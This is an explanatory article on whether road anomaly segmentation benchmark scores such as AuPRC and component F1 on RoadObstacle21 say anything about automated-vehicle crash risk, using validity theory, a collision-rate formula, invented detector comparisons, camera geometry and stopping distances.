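# Do road anomaly benchmark scores say anything about the crash risk of automated vehicles?

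## What road anomaly benchmarks measure

Road anomaly benchmarks are public tests of how well computer-vision models find unexpected objects, such as a lost tyre, a crate or a sheep, in photographs of roads. The organisers publish a set of images and usually keep the correct answers private. Research groups submit models, and the organisers rank them by how well they mark the pixels of the unexpected objects. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of the most widely used of these tests.

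Road anomaly benchmarks were developed mainly for automated driving. *Segment Me If You Can*, a set of slides about the benchmark by Chan, Lis and colleagues, puts perception failures "at the heart of past accidents". A high score may therefore suggest a lower crash risk, although the benchmark's developers warn against reading it as a safety guarantee. Whether it does depends first on what the score counts, which is pixels and patches in still images, many steps before a vehicle brakes.

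### A fixed list of classes

Most of the models build on semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel in an image. Researchers fix the list of classes before training. For road scenes, the list usually comes from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, and has 19 classes: road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic light, traffic sign, vegetation, terrain, sky, person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle. Cityscapes scores ordinary segmentation by intersection over union. For the class "car", this is the number of pixels the model correctly labels as car, divided by the number that show a car, are labeled as car, or both.

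For each pixel, the network computes 19 numbers, one per class, and a function called softmax turns them into shares that add up to 100%. None of the classes is "something else", so a wooden crate on the road has to come out as road, car or a patchwork of the two. Often the shares aren't spread evenly across the classes, so they give no sign that the object is unfamiliar. *From Pixel to Mask* (Zhao, Li and Guo, 2025) describes networks that assign unfamiliar objects to familiar classes with high confidence. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) shows an example in which a standard segmentation model misses obstacles in the street. If the crate comes out as road, the later stages of the driving system receive free road as input where the crate stands.

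Anomaly segmentation addresses this problem by also giving every pixel a score for how likely it is to belong to something outside the class list. Chan and colleagues divide the task into detecting road anomalies and detecting road obstacles. A road anomaly is an object that fits none of the trained classes, wherever it appears in the scene. A car in an odd colour does not count. A road obstacle is any object on the drivable road, whether or not its class is known. They added the obstacle task partly because the borders between classes are blurry (a rickshaw might or might not count as a car) and partly because a vehicle needs the road ahead to be clear of all objects. A cow in a field is only an anomaly, a broken-down car in the lane is only an obstacle, and the crate is both because it is on the road and fits no trained class.

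### From pixel scores to a flagged region

The model first computes an anomaly score for each of the roughly two million pixels in a 1920 × 1080 photograph of the crate. The oldest method gives high scores to pixels whose largest softmax probability is low. This method is weak because the model can also split probability between similar classes, such as truck and bus, and so give a known object a high anomaly score. Later methods estimate how common a pixel's internal features are among known objects, or rebuild the image from the predicted labels and look for mismatches. Others use outlier exposure, in which researchers paste foreign objects into the training images and train the network to give them high scores.

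Recent leading methods score whole image segments. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) uses features from large pretrained vision models to estimate how likely each small patch of the image is under the known classes. It then averages the resulting anomaly scores over segments drawn by SAM3, a general-purpose segmentation model, and sets the score to the minimum wherever SAM3 detects road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation or sky.

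The result is a heat map, and to mark out objects on it, someone has to choose a threshold above which a pixel counts as flagged. With a low threshold the model also flags shadows and tar patches, and with a high one it misses the crate. By default, SegmentMeIfYouCan uses the threshold that gives the best pixel result on the test data itself. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, object that this is no guide for deployment, where engineers rarely have enough labelled unknown objects to tune a threshold. They add that some methods work only within a narrow range of thresholds, which the usual scores don't show. The objection seems right, and it means that the component-level results below assume a somewhat better threshold than a real vehicle would have.

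Finally, the procedure joins neighbouring flagged pixels into regions and discards those smaller than 50 pixels on the obstacle track or 500 on the anomaly track. Chan and colleagues took these limits from the smallest labelled objects. Shoeb and colleagues point out that the filter can delete correct detections of small objects as well as scattered false alarms, so it may raise or lower a method's score. On the obstacle track, pixels outside the road do not count.

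### AuPRC, FPR95 and the component score

Suppose, for example, that the evaluated part of the photograph has 100,000 pixels, of which 900 show a crate, 100 show a piece of exhaust pipe, and 99,000 show bare road. The model's scores fall into four bands, so there are four thresholds to try. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to an obstacle. Recall is the share of obstacle pixels that the model flags.

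| Threshold | Obstacle pixels flagged | Road pixels flagged | Precision | Recall | Road wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 800 (crate only) | 0 | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| High | 900 (crate only) | 300 | 75% | 90% | 0.3% |
| Low | 950 (crate and half the pipe) | 1,980 | 32% | 95% | 2% |
| Lowest | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

AuPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. Many papers call it average precision, or AP. It is calculated by multiplying each gain in recall by the precision at that threshold and adding the results. Here that is 0.80 × 1.00 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.32 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.89 (89%). FPR95 is the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels. Here it is 2%.

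The component-level score counts regions. At the very high threshold, which gives the best balance of precision and recall, the model produces one region of 800 pixels on the crate and nothing on the pipe. The benchmark counts an obstacle as found if the overlap between it and the flagged pixels exceeds a set limit, and counts a flagged region as false if too little of it lies on any obstacle. The crate's overlap is 800/900, or 89%, so the tally is one obstacle found (TP), one missed (FN) and no false region (FP). The formula is

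F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP) = 2 / (2 + 1 + 0) ≈ 0.67.

The organisers average F1 over eleven overlap limits from 25% to 75%, which doesn't change the result here. The model misses the pipe, one of two obstacles, but still has an AuPRC of 89% because the pipe holds only a tenth of the obstacle pixels. If the model also flags a 60-pixel tar patch at the highest threshold, AuPRC drops to about 84% and F1 to 0.50.

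The benchmark measures overlap with an adjusted version of intersection over union. When one flagged region covers two adjacent obstacles, the ordinary version heavily penalises the region for the pixels on the neighbouring obstacle, while the adjusted version leaves those pixels out. In an example from the benchmark's slides, the adjustment raises the overlap for one object from about 22% to 68%. This is reasonable for driving, since a vehicle that avoids the whole flagged region does not need to distinguish the two obstacles.

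AuPRC also depends on prevalence, the share of pixels in the data that belong to obstacles. Random scores would produce an AuPRC equal to that share. The pixel counts that Chan and colleagues publish imply a chance level of about 14% on their anomaly images and 0.3% on their obstacle images, so the same AuPRC on both tracks does not mean that the tracks are equally difficult.

### The test sets

Most of the published scores come from four collections, one of which has two parts. The counts below come from Chan and colleagues and from Zhao and colleagues.

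| Test set | Images | Scenes | Object types | Origin | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound (2016) | 2,104, about half for testing | 13 | 9 or 37, depending on the count | Frames from videos of real streets | Germany |
| Fishyscapes Static (2021) | 30 public, 1,000 private | Cityscapes street views | Classes absent from Cityscapes, such as animals and household items | Cut-out objects pasted into photographs | No real encounter |
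| Fishyscapes Lost & Found (2021) | 100 public, 275 private | 12 | 7 | Relabelled selection from LostAndFound | Germany |
| RoadAnomaly21 (2021) | 10 public, 100 private | 100 | 26 | Photographs from the web | Worldwide |
| RoadObstacle21 (2021) | 30 public, 327 private | 8 | 31 | Photographs by the researchers, with objects placed on the road | Switzerland and Germany |

"Private" here means that the labels are withheld. This makes it harder to tune a method to them, but groups can still do so by submitting repeatedly and comparing scores.

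Zhao and colleagues count 37 obstacle types in LostAndFound and Chan and colleagues count 9, probably because one number is for individual objects and the other for kinds of object. Chan and colleagues also found images with labelling errors, and images in which children and bicycles were marked as anomalies although both belong to known Cityscapes classes. They removed these images and called the cleaned test set LostAndFound-NoKnown, which has 1,043 images and 1,709 obstacle components (connected patches of obstacle pixels).

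RoadAnomaly21 has 262 components in its 100 test images, each covering from 0.5% to 40% of the picture. An image can show, for example, a horse-drawn carriage filling much of the street. RoadObstacle21 is the set most relevant to crash risk. Its 327 test images include snow and night scenes and contain 388 obstacle components, each covering about 0.1% of the image on average. Chan and colleagues left a further 85 images of night and extreme weather, such as snowstorms, out of their experiments because the scenes differ so much from the training data. The 327 images come from only eight scenes and vary the object and its distance far more than the road, so a RoadObstacle21 score is based on a number of independent road situations closer to eight than to 327.

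Fishyscapes Static deserves the least weight here. Its images are street photographs with objects pasted in. Shoeb and colleagues excluded it from their survey because this closely resembles outlier exposure, so a model may score well by detecting the pasting.

### Leading scores in 2026

In the first results, which date from 2021 and are now outdated, thresholding the softmax share gave an AuPRC of 15.7% on RoadObstacle21. Maximized entropy, the best of the original baselines, reached 85.1%, but at an overlap limit of 50% it still missed 177 of the 388 obstacle components and produced 158 false regions.

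Pixel scores have since come close to the maximum. The table shows results on RoadObstacle21. The last row is from Delić and colleagues, and the others are from the survey by Shoeb and colleagues.

| Method | AuPRC | FPR95 | Component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax (2021 baseline) | 15.7% | 16.6% | 6.3% |
| Maximized entropy (2021 baseline) | 85.1% | 0.75% | 48.5% |
| LR | 92.0% | 0.20% | 78.4% |
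| UNO | 93.2% | 0.16% | 77.7% |
| UEM | 94.4% | 0.10% | 43.3% |
| RbA | 95.1% | 0.08% | 57.4% |
| SAFe (2026) | 95.5% | 0.04% | not reported |

On RoadAnomaly21, Delić and colleagues report an AuPRC of 95.9% for SAFe, slightly below the 96.3% of UNO, an earlier method with the same first author. An FPR95 of 0.04% amounts to roughly 320 road pixels on a RoadObstacle21 image if the errors are spread evenly over the images. Those pixels could form several regions above the 50-pixel limit, or none if they are scattered.

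Shoeb and colleagues call the existing data sets saturated. That is fair for AuPRC on these two tracks, but much less so for component F1, where the best method in their survey reaches 78.4%. The two metrics also rank the methods differently. UEM beats maximized entropy by more than nine points of AuPRC but loses to it on component F1. Anyone who cares about whole obstacles would choose LR or UNO over the two methods that lead the survey on AuPRC.

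On LostAndFound-NoKnown, LR has the best component F1 in the survey, 72.6%, but an FPR95 of 100%. This is probably because LR relies on a segmentation model that returns masks only where it receives a prompt. Obstacles without a mask get the lowest possible score, so catching 95% of the obstacle pixels requires flagging the whole road.

Scores are lower on harder versions of the task. OoDIS, an extension of the same benchmarks, requires a separate mask for each object, and SAFe has an average precision of 41.7% on its obstacle images. Delić and colleagues also tested SAFe on ISSU, a larger benchmark from 2025 that includes video as well as still images. When trained only on Cityscapes, SAFe had an AuPRC on the ISSU videos of 85.8% for obstacles on the road and 28.7% for anomalies anywhere in the scene.

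Scores on Fishyscapes Lost & Found are hard to compare across papers. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports an AuPRC of 69.5% for its own method and 46.0% for an older one, Mask2Anomaly. Yan and Elger list Mask2Anomaly at 69.4%, presumably because they used the 100 public validation images. On those images they report 75.0% for their own method, which they call the highest of all. Delić and colleagues, also using the validation images, report 81.8% for UNO and 89.1% after refinement with SAM3.

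None of these figures includes computing time. SAFe needs 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, and SAM3 accounts for three quarters of that time. Shoeb and colleagues also judge UNO and RbA too large for real-time use in a vehicle.

### Where an anomaly map enters the driving software

Driving software traditionally runs in stages, though some newer systems merge several of them into one network. Perception uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to detect objects, lanes and free road. Tracking links detections from one moment to the next and estimates each object's position and speed. Prediction estimates where each object will go. Planning sets the vehicle's path and speed, and control carries out the plan by steering, braking and accelerating.

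Perception software produces an anomaly map, which is a grid of scores laid out like the camera image. The planner uses positions in metres, so the software must add the distance to each flagged region, for instance from lidar or two cameras. Tracking can then check whether the region persists over several frames, after which the planner can treat it as blocked space. The map could also serve as a general alarm. Zhao and colleagues describe a system that detects its own limits and alerts the driver or switches to more cautious driving.

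Both routes raise problems that a pixel score does not measure. The ordinary segmentation may label a patch as road while the anomaly map flags it, and Zhao and colleagues warn that such contradictions can confuse the decision-making modules. Predicting movement is also difficult without an object class, because a dog and a cardboard box may produce similar flagged regions even though only the dog is likely to run. The benchmarks measure performance on the camera image alone, before these later steps, and Delić and colleagues list integration with the control loop as future work.

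## The argument from a score to crash risk, premise by premise

A benchmark score that doesn't guarantee safety could still be evidence about crash risk. Someone might infer from the scores, for example, that a vehicle using a leading method would crash less often than one using an older method. Researchers in psychology and education have long had to justify conclusions drawn from test scores, and their vocabulary helps to show what it would take to justify this one.

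### Construct, external and criterion validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture. For a road anomaly benchmark, this means the degree to which AuPRC measures hazard detection. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two threats to construct validity. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test covers only part of the ability. Benchmarks that use still photographs have this problem because a vehicle has to recognise an obstacle while approaching it. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something other than the ability affects the score. For example, a model can gain AuPRC by tracing the outline of a large, nearby sofa more exactly, even though it had already detected the sofa.

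External validity is the degree to which a result holds for other objects, places, conditions and systems. A detector that finds every crate on a dry Swiss road may miss a mattress on a wet road elsewhere. Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts the outcome of interest, here collisions. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes a concurrent form from a predictive one, which concerns whether a score predicts performance in real-world deployment.

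A score can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a detector finds real hazards on every kind of road, but the vehicle's lidar would have found the same ones anyway. The score then has construct and external validity, yet a better score doesn't mean fewer crashes. High scores can also go together with low crash rates even if the detectors contribute nothing, because the richest companies might have the best detectors as well as the best brakes and planners. A correlation across vehicles would therefore not prove that improving the detector prevents crashes.

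Authors define these terms differently, so keeping the questions separate matters more than the labels. *Making Intelligence* (2022) treats predictive validity as a form of external validity, while *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) calls construct validity an external validity issue. The psychologist Samuel Messick, whose scheme appears in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), counted both generalisation to other settings and prediction of external criteria as aspects of construct validity.

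Messick also held that validity belongs to the inference drawn from a score, not to the test itself, and *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) adopts this view for machine learning. AuPRC may well support the claim that one method separates unusual pixels from ordinary ones better than another on a given set of images, but a claim about crashes needs its own justification.

### The four premises

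Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, explain what such a justification requires for machine-learning benchmarks. A score alone supports at most a claim about how a model would do on more data of the same kind. Even that claim normally requires a large enough test set of independent samples, which the eight scenes of RoadObstacle21 hardly provide. Any broader conclusion needs further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the conclusion exactly, listing the assumptions, collecting evidence for and against each, and narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports. They caution that one failed step may be enough to invalidate the inference.

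The conclusion "a better score means fewer crashes" rests on four premises:

1. The score weights errors by how much they matter.
2. The obstacles and roads in the test resemble those that the vehicle meets in service.
3. The vehicle acts rightly on what the detector flags.
4. Such obstacles cause enough crashes for the difference to show.

The first premise can fail even in a well-made benchmark. ImageNet, a large image classification benchmark, accepts an answer if the correct label is among a model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a model gets full marks for a photograph of a miniature schnauzer if it guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan", while a model that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer and some plausible street objects gets no marks.

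Road anomaly benchmarks might still rank detectors by safety even if their scores can't predict absolute crash rates. Results from ImageNet lend this some support. When researchers rebuilt its test set with the original collection method, models did about 11% to 14% worse but kept their order, and the order also largely carried over to other image sets. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that rankings transfer better than absolute scores. However, the ImageNet researchers only moved between sets of labelled photographs. Going from a benchmark score to crash risk also adds a vehicle and changes the metric, and changing the metric alone is enough to reorder the methods on RoadObstacle21.

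### A formula for collisions

An encounter is one approach of a vehicle to one obstacle, from the moment the obstacle becomes visible until the vehicle passes it, stops or hits it. Encounters come in kinds, such as a crate on a city street at noon or a lost tyre on a motorway at night. Summing over the kinds k gives

Collisions per km = Σₖ λₖ [mₖ aₖ + (1 − mₖ) cₖ] + f h

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
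| λ | Encounters of this kind per km |
| m | Chance of a miss, meaning that the vehicle does not detect the obstacle, or not in time to act |
| a | Chance of a collision after a miss |
| c | Chance of a collision despite detection |
| f | False alarms per km to which the vehicle reacts |
| h | Chance that such a reaction causes a collision |

The last term is separate because false alarms can occur without an obstacle. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) lists the typical hazard, in which a vehicle brakes hard for no reason and another hits it from behind.

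A simpler, related formula appears in an annex to ISO 21448, the international standard for hazards caused by shortcomings in a system's specification or performance. It multiplies the rate of a hazardous behaviour by probabilities for exposure, controllability and severity. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, object that several behaviours and scenarios can lead to the same harm, so the calculation should sum over them. They add that the annex treats the probabilities as known from field data, although these depend on the vehicle. For example, a vehicle that prefers motorways will drive behind trucks more often.

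Summing over k resolves the first objection but not the second. Two vehicles with the same detector can still have different crash rates, because route choice changes λ and speed changes a.

Reliability engineers call the pattern of λ values an operational profile, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses this profile to estimate how often a classifier fails, since the reliability of software depends on how people use it.

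The accident model in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) has counterparts to a and c. In this model, a vehicle detects a hazard at once, detects it late or overlooks it. An overlooked hazard can resolve itself, for example when the car ahead speeds up again, so a can be below 1. A detected hazard can still end in a collision when another car cuts in too closely, so c can be above 0. Stationary obstacles such as crates can't move out of the way, so a is probably higher for them than for braking cars, although a vehicle may still pass beside an obstacle it never detected.

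Popov and colleagues also compared the two sources of failure. With a perfect driving policy (the software that decides how to respond) and a 1 in 1,000 chance of overlooking each hazard, the probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours was about 0.1%. With perfect perception and a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵, it was 1.2%. This would make c more important than m, but the comparison is weak because it sets a probability per hazard against a rate over time, and the researchers assumed both values.

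### What a benchmark contributes

A benchmark provides evidence about m but not about λ, a or c. The test set can't be used to estimate λ because the organisers choose the mix of obstacles, and it can't be used to estimate a or c because no collision can occur in a still photograph. FPR95 has some bearing on f, but it is measured on pixels in photographs of roads with obstacles, whereas most of a vehicle's false alarms would probably come from long stretches of road without any.

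Even for m, the score gives only partial information. The formula uses a separate m for each kind of encounter, but the score pools them all. The score also describes one camera model, while m describes a vehicle with all its sensors. When the camera model and the lidar each miss 10% of crates, the vehicle misses 1% if the two fail independently and 10% if they fail on the same crates.

m also describes a whole encounter, whereas a benchmark tests single images. Czarnecki and Kuwajima analyzed a car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and brakes gently to a stop over 15 seconds. They divided the approach into 150 0.1-second steps and interrupted the braking during some of them. With fewer than 19 interrupted steps, the car always avoided a collision by braking harder afterwards. A single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment led to an impact at 6 m/s.

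Two detectors with the same recall can therefore differ greatly in safety. Suppose that two detectors each have a recall of 95% on a benchmark of single photographs. The first misses every obstacle in a random 5% of images. In the braking case, it would miss the obstacle in seven or eight of the 150 steps and almost never cause a collision. The second misses the same 5% of obstacles every time they appear, so the car never brakes for them.

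### Two invented detectors

The numbers in this example are invented. A vehicle drives on slow streets and fast roads, and its engineers can choose between detector A and detector B. Obstacles are the same size on both types of road, but on fast roads the vehicle must detect them from five times as far away, where they cover a twenty-fifth as many pixels.

| | Slow streets | Fast roads |
|---|---|---|
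| Encounters per million km (λ) | 8 | 2 |
| Chance of a collision after a miss (a) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Pixels per obstacle | 3,600 | 144 |
| Obstacles missed by A | 5% | 60% |
| Obstacles missed by B | 30% | 10% |

The test set has equal numbers of both kinds of obstacle. Assume that a detector flags either all of an obstacle's pixels or none, that neither detector has false alarms, and that the vehicle avoids every obstacle it detects (c = 0). The share of obstacle pixels that each detector flags is then

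A: (0.95 × 3,600 + 0.40 × 144) / 3,744 ≈ 93%

B: (0.70 × 3,600 + 0.90 × 144) / 3,744 ≈ 71%

With no false alarms, AuPRC would be close to these figures. The collisions per million km are

A: 8 × 0.05 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.60 × 0.6 = 0.08 + 0.72 = 0.80

B: 8 × 0.30 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60

Detector A has a far better pixel score, but the vehicle has a third more collisions when it uses A. This happens because the pixel score and the collision count weight the two kinds of road differently. A has the lower average miss rate whenever slow streets get more than two thirds of the weight.

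| What is counted | Weight of slow streets | Weight of fast roads | Better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle pixels in the test set | 96% | 4% | A |
| Obstacles in the test set | 50% | 50% | B |
| Encounters on the road (λ) | 80% | 20% | A |
| Collisions if the vehicle missed everything (λ × a) | 57% | 43% | B |

Only the last row has the right weights for crash risk when c is 0. Counting whole obstacles, as component-level scores do, also puts B first, but only because two errors happen to offset each other. The count does not reflect the greater danger of misses on fast roads, and the test set contains more fast-road obstacles than the vehicle would meet in practice. If the organisers matched the test set to the realistic 8 to 2 mix, A would find 84% of the obstacles and B 74%, so the count would wrongly put A first. Fixing the second premise without the first can therefore make a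 benchmark more misleading.

Which detector is safer also depends on numbers that no benchmark contains. If a on slow streets is 0.3 instead of 0.2, both detectors lead to 0.84 collisions per million km. If the planner instead ignores small flagged regions on fast roads to avoid braking for shadows, detection makes no difference there and c rises to 0.6. A then becomes safer, with 1.28 collisions per million km against 1.68 for the other detector. The third premise fails in this case, and the ranking reverses even though neither detector has changed.

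Accounting for severity shifts the comparison in the opposite direction. Popov and colleagues treat collisions above 15 m/s as serious and those below as minor. If all the fast-road collisions in the example happen above that speed and all the slow-street ones below it, A leads to six times as many serious collisions as B. In their model, too, the same chance of overlooking a hazard adds more serious accidents in fast driving between intersections than in fast driving through them. They infer that developers should first improve perception for fast driving between intersections.

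Such reversals also occur outside invented examples. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, show that common evaluation methods can rank models wrongly with high probability, even when the differences in performance are large. Their cases come from cross-validation, clustering and language models, so we can't tell from them how often wrong rankings occur in anomaly segmentation.

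Such a reversal can happen only if each detector is better than the other at something. If one detector misses fewer obstacles of every kind and has no more false alarms, the vehicle has fewer collisions with it whatever the values of λ and a, as long as detection lowers the chance of a collision (c is below a). Separate miss rates for near and far obstacles, or for slow and fast roads, would therefore be much better evidence than one pooled score.

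False alarms could cancel B's advantage of 0.20 collisions per million km. If one in 10,000 unnecessary hard brakings leads to a collision, 2,000 additional ones per million km, or one every 500 km, would cancel it.

The fourth premise depends on how much driving is done. With rates of 0.80 and 0.60 collisions per million km, a company would have to drive about 135 million km with each detector before the expected difference reached the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. That assumes the company can tell which crashes were collisions with road obstacles. If it can compare only total crash counts, and other causes add 4 crashes per million km, the distance rises to about 900 million km per detector. Popov and colleagues consider it impractical to collect enough trial driving to demonstrate safety before mass deployment, which is much of the reason for wanting a cheaper substitute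 such as a benchmark score.

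## Distance, speed and the time left to act

In the example of detectors A and B, an obstacle covered 3,600 pixels on a slow street but only 144 on a fast road. Both numbers follow from camera geometry. A faster vehicle must find an obstacle from farther away, where the obstacle covers fewer pixels. A score that counts pixels therefore gives the least weight to distant obstacles, which a fast vehicle most needs to find.

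### How pixel area falls with distance

In the simplest model of a camera, an object of width W at distance Z has a width in the image of

w = f · W / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels. Height follows the same rule, so a square object facing the camera covers

w² = (f · W / Z)²

pixels. Doubling the distance halves the width and the height and leaves a quarter of the pixels.

With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a box 30 cm wide and 30 cm high is 60 pixels wide at 10 m, 12 at 50 m and 6 at 100 m. The area it covers falls from 3,600 pixels to 144 and then 36. This focal length is realistic. Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) used a camera with a focal length of 2,300 pixels in *Lost and Found*, the paper that introduced the LostAndFound collection. With that camera, the box would cover about 190 pixels at 50 m and 48 at 100 m.

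If a test contains equal numbers of boxes at 10 m and 50 m, the far boxes hold less than 4% of the obstacle pixels, as in the test set for detectors A and B. A detector that flags 98.8% of the pixels on the near boxes and none on the far ones reaches 95% pixel recall, although it misses half of the boxes. If the same number of boxes is added at 100 m, the near boxes still hold 95.2% of the obstacle pixels, so a detector can reach 95% recall while missing two thirds of the boxes. FPR95 measures false alarms at 95% recall, so a low FPR95 is no evidence that the detector finds anything beyond 10 m.

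Obstacle sizes vary more in RoadObstacle21 than in this example. According to Chan and colleagues, its obstacles range from 18 to 77,435 pixels, so the largest counts as much in a pixel score as 4,300 of the smallest. The average obstacle covers about 2,000 pixels, as a 30 cm box would at 13 m with a focal length of 2,000 pixels. The real distances may differ, because the obstacles vary in size and the focal length may be different. When Chan and colleagues sorted the obstacles into eight groups by size, the early methods failed to flag a single pixel of small obstacles far more often than of large ones.

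Pinggera and colleagues tried to speed up their detector, which compares the views of two cameras to find surfaces that stand up from the road, by halving the width and height of the images. This saved computing time but made detection worse, mainly for the smallest obstacles at long distances, so the harm became visible when they switched to a measure that gives every obstacle equal weight.

Component-level scores reduce this bias, as the example of the crate and the exhaust pipe showed. OoDIS, the extension that requires a separate mask for each object, also counts objects instead of pixels. Nekrasov, Zhou and colleagues (2024) justify this choice partly by the need to detect distant anomalies early enough to react. They include objects as small as 10 pixels, which is how large the 30 cm box appears at 190 m.

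SegmentMeIfYouCan is less suited to such distances because the default procedure on its obstacle track deletes regions smaller than 50 pixels. The 30 cm box shrinks to that size at about 85 m, so beyond that distance this filter would delete even a perfect outline of it. So far the filter has removed few correct detections. When Chan and colleagues turned it off, maximized entropy still missed the same number of obstacles at an overlap limit of 50%, and its false regions rose almost fivefold. Another early method found four more obstacles but produced over 4,000 more false regions. The early methods probably outlined very small obstacles too poorly for the filter to matter. The filter could remove more correct detections from a better detector, although research groups may replace it with their own procedure.

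### Stopping distance

A vehicle at speed v that starts braking after a delay t and then slows down at a constant rate b needs a distance of

d = v · t + v² / (2b)

to stop. The table assumes a delay of 0.5 seconds, from the moment the camera takes the picture until the brakes act, and a deceleration of 6 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road. The last column gives the size of the 30 cm box at that distance, again with a focal length of 2,000 pixels.

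| Speed | Stopping distance | Time to collision at that distance | Pixels on the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 1.7 s | 679 |
| 80 km/h | 52 m | 2.4 s | 132 |
| 100 km/h | 78 m | 2.8 s | 59 |
| 130 km/h | 127 m | 3.5 s | 22 |

Increasing speed from 50 to 130 km/h, a factor of 2.6, reduces the number of pixels the box covers when the vehicle has to find it by a factor of about 30. The drop is steep because braking distance grows with the square of speed, and pixel area falls with the square of distance. Above about 105 km/h, the vehicle has to find the box while it covers fewer than 50 pixels, which is below the obstacle track's default limit.

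These figures are sensitive to the assumptions. If the road is slippery and the vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 142 m to stop from 100 km/h. At that distance, the box covers 18 pixels. Doubling the focal length quadruples the pixel count but narrows the view. The vehicle may also be able to steer around the box, which can take less distance than stopping.

By the same formula, a vehicle can stop within 10 m only if it is driving at about 30 km/h or slower. In the test with boxes at 10 m and 50 m, a vehicle driving faster than that would hit the boxes at 10 m even if it detected them perfectly in that image. Those boxes account for over 96% of the obstacle pixels.

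Some published detection ranges can be converted to stopping speeds in the same way. Pinggera and colleagues report that their method can detect obstacles only 5 cm high at 20 m with few false alarms, which is enough distance to stop from 46 km/h. In *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars*, Ramos, Gehrig and colleagues (2016) report that the same method has a range of less than 40 m for very small obstacles, because an obstacle must have a certain height in pixels. A distance of 40 m is enough to stop from 69 km/h. They combined the method with a neural network that labels each pixel as free road, unexpected obstacle or background. The combined system detected over 90% of obstacles at distances of up to 50 m, enough to stop from 78 km/h.

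A detection rate at a stated distance is much more useful for estimating crash risk than an AuPRC. However, this rate is old and probably optimistic. Ramos and colleagues trained the network on obstacles from LostAndFound, and only 9 of the 35 objects in the test set were absent from the training set. Anomaly segmentation is harder because the network isn't supposed to be trained on any of the objects it has to detect.

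A late detection can still reduce the harm. If a vehicle at 100 km/h detects the box at 50 m, it hits the box at about 66 km/h, with less than half its original kinetic energy. If the vehicle detects the box at 10 m, it hits the box at full speed because it travels almost 14 m before the brakes act.

### From single images to a whole approach

Whether a vehicle detects an obstacle in time depends on when it first makes a usable detection. RoadObstacle21 can't be used to measure this because each image is taken from a single distance. Chan and colleagues selected some of the images from sequences according to distance, which they judged "at a rough guess". Several images can show the same obstacle from different distances, so someone could try to put them in order to reconstruct the approach. The file names are meant to give the order, but *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025),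 a survey of road data sets, reports that it is sometimes wrong or reversed. Even the correct order would not show how many metres were left at the first detection.

LostAndFound is better suited to this purpose. It has 112 video sequences filmed with a pair of cameras, with labels on every tenth frame, or about 19 per sequence. Researchers can estimate the distance to each obstacle from the two views, but the usual scores pool all the frames.

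A hit rate pooled over all frames doesn't show how early a detector first flags an obstacle. Suppose a car approaches the box at a steady 100 km/h and its camera records the box from 100 m away. One detector flags the box in every second frame, starting with the first. Another flags nothing until the box is 50 m away and then flags it in every frame. Both have a per-frame hit rate of 50%, but the first detector's initial warning leaves 22 m more than the car needs to stop, while the second's leaves 28 m too little.

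Looking only at the frames that come early enough removes this problem but leaves another. Between 100 m and 78 m, the car has 0.8 seconds, or about eight frames at ten frames per second. Suppose that the per-frame hit rate in this stretch is 50%. If errors in different frames are independent, the chance of missing the box in all eight is

(1 − 0.5)⁸ ≈ 0.4%

It is unrealistic, though, to assume that misses are independent from frame to frame. Consecutive frames show the same object in the same light and at nearly the same size, so whatever makes the detector miss the box in one frame will probably make it miss the box in the next. If the detector fails on the same half of the boxes in every frame, it misses 50% of them. In a milder case, the detector has a 90% chance per frame of detecting a box if it is in the easy half and a 10% chance if it is in the hard half. It then misses about 22%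 of the boxes, nearly all of them hard ones.

The calculation changes again if the software waits for confirmation before it brakes, which would help it avoid braking for false detections. At one setting, the method of Pinggera and colleagues produced about three false detections per image, which would be 60 per second at 20 images per second. *Depth and Image Fusion for Road Obstacle Detection Using Stereo Camera* (2025) suggests filtering out detections that last only a few frames, but warns that this also affects the detection of real objects. The next table shows the share of boxes missed when one hit is enough and when the software requires three consecutive hits. The per-frame hit rate is 50% in every row.

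| Errors between frames | Missed if one hit is enough | Missed if three hits in a row are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.4% | 58% |
| Half of the boxes easy (90%), half hard (10%) | 22% | 51% |
| Half always found, half never | 50% | 50% |

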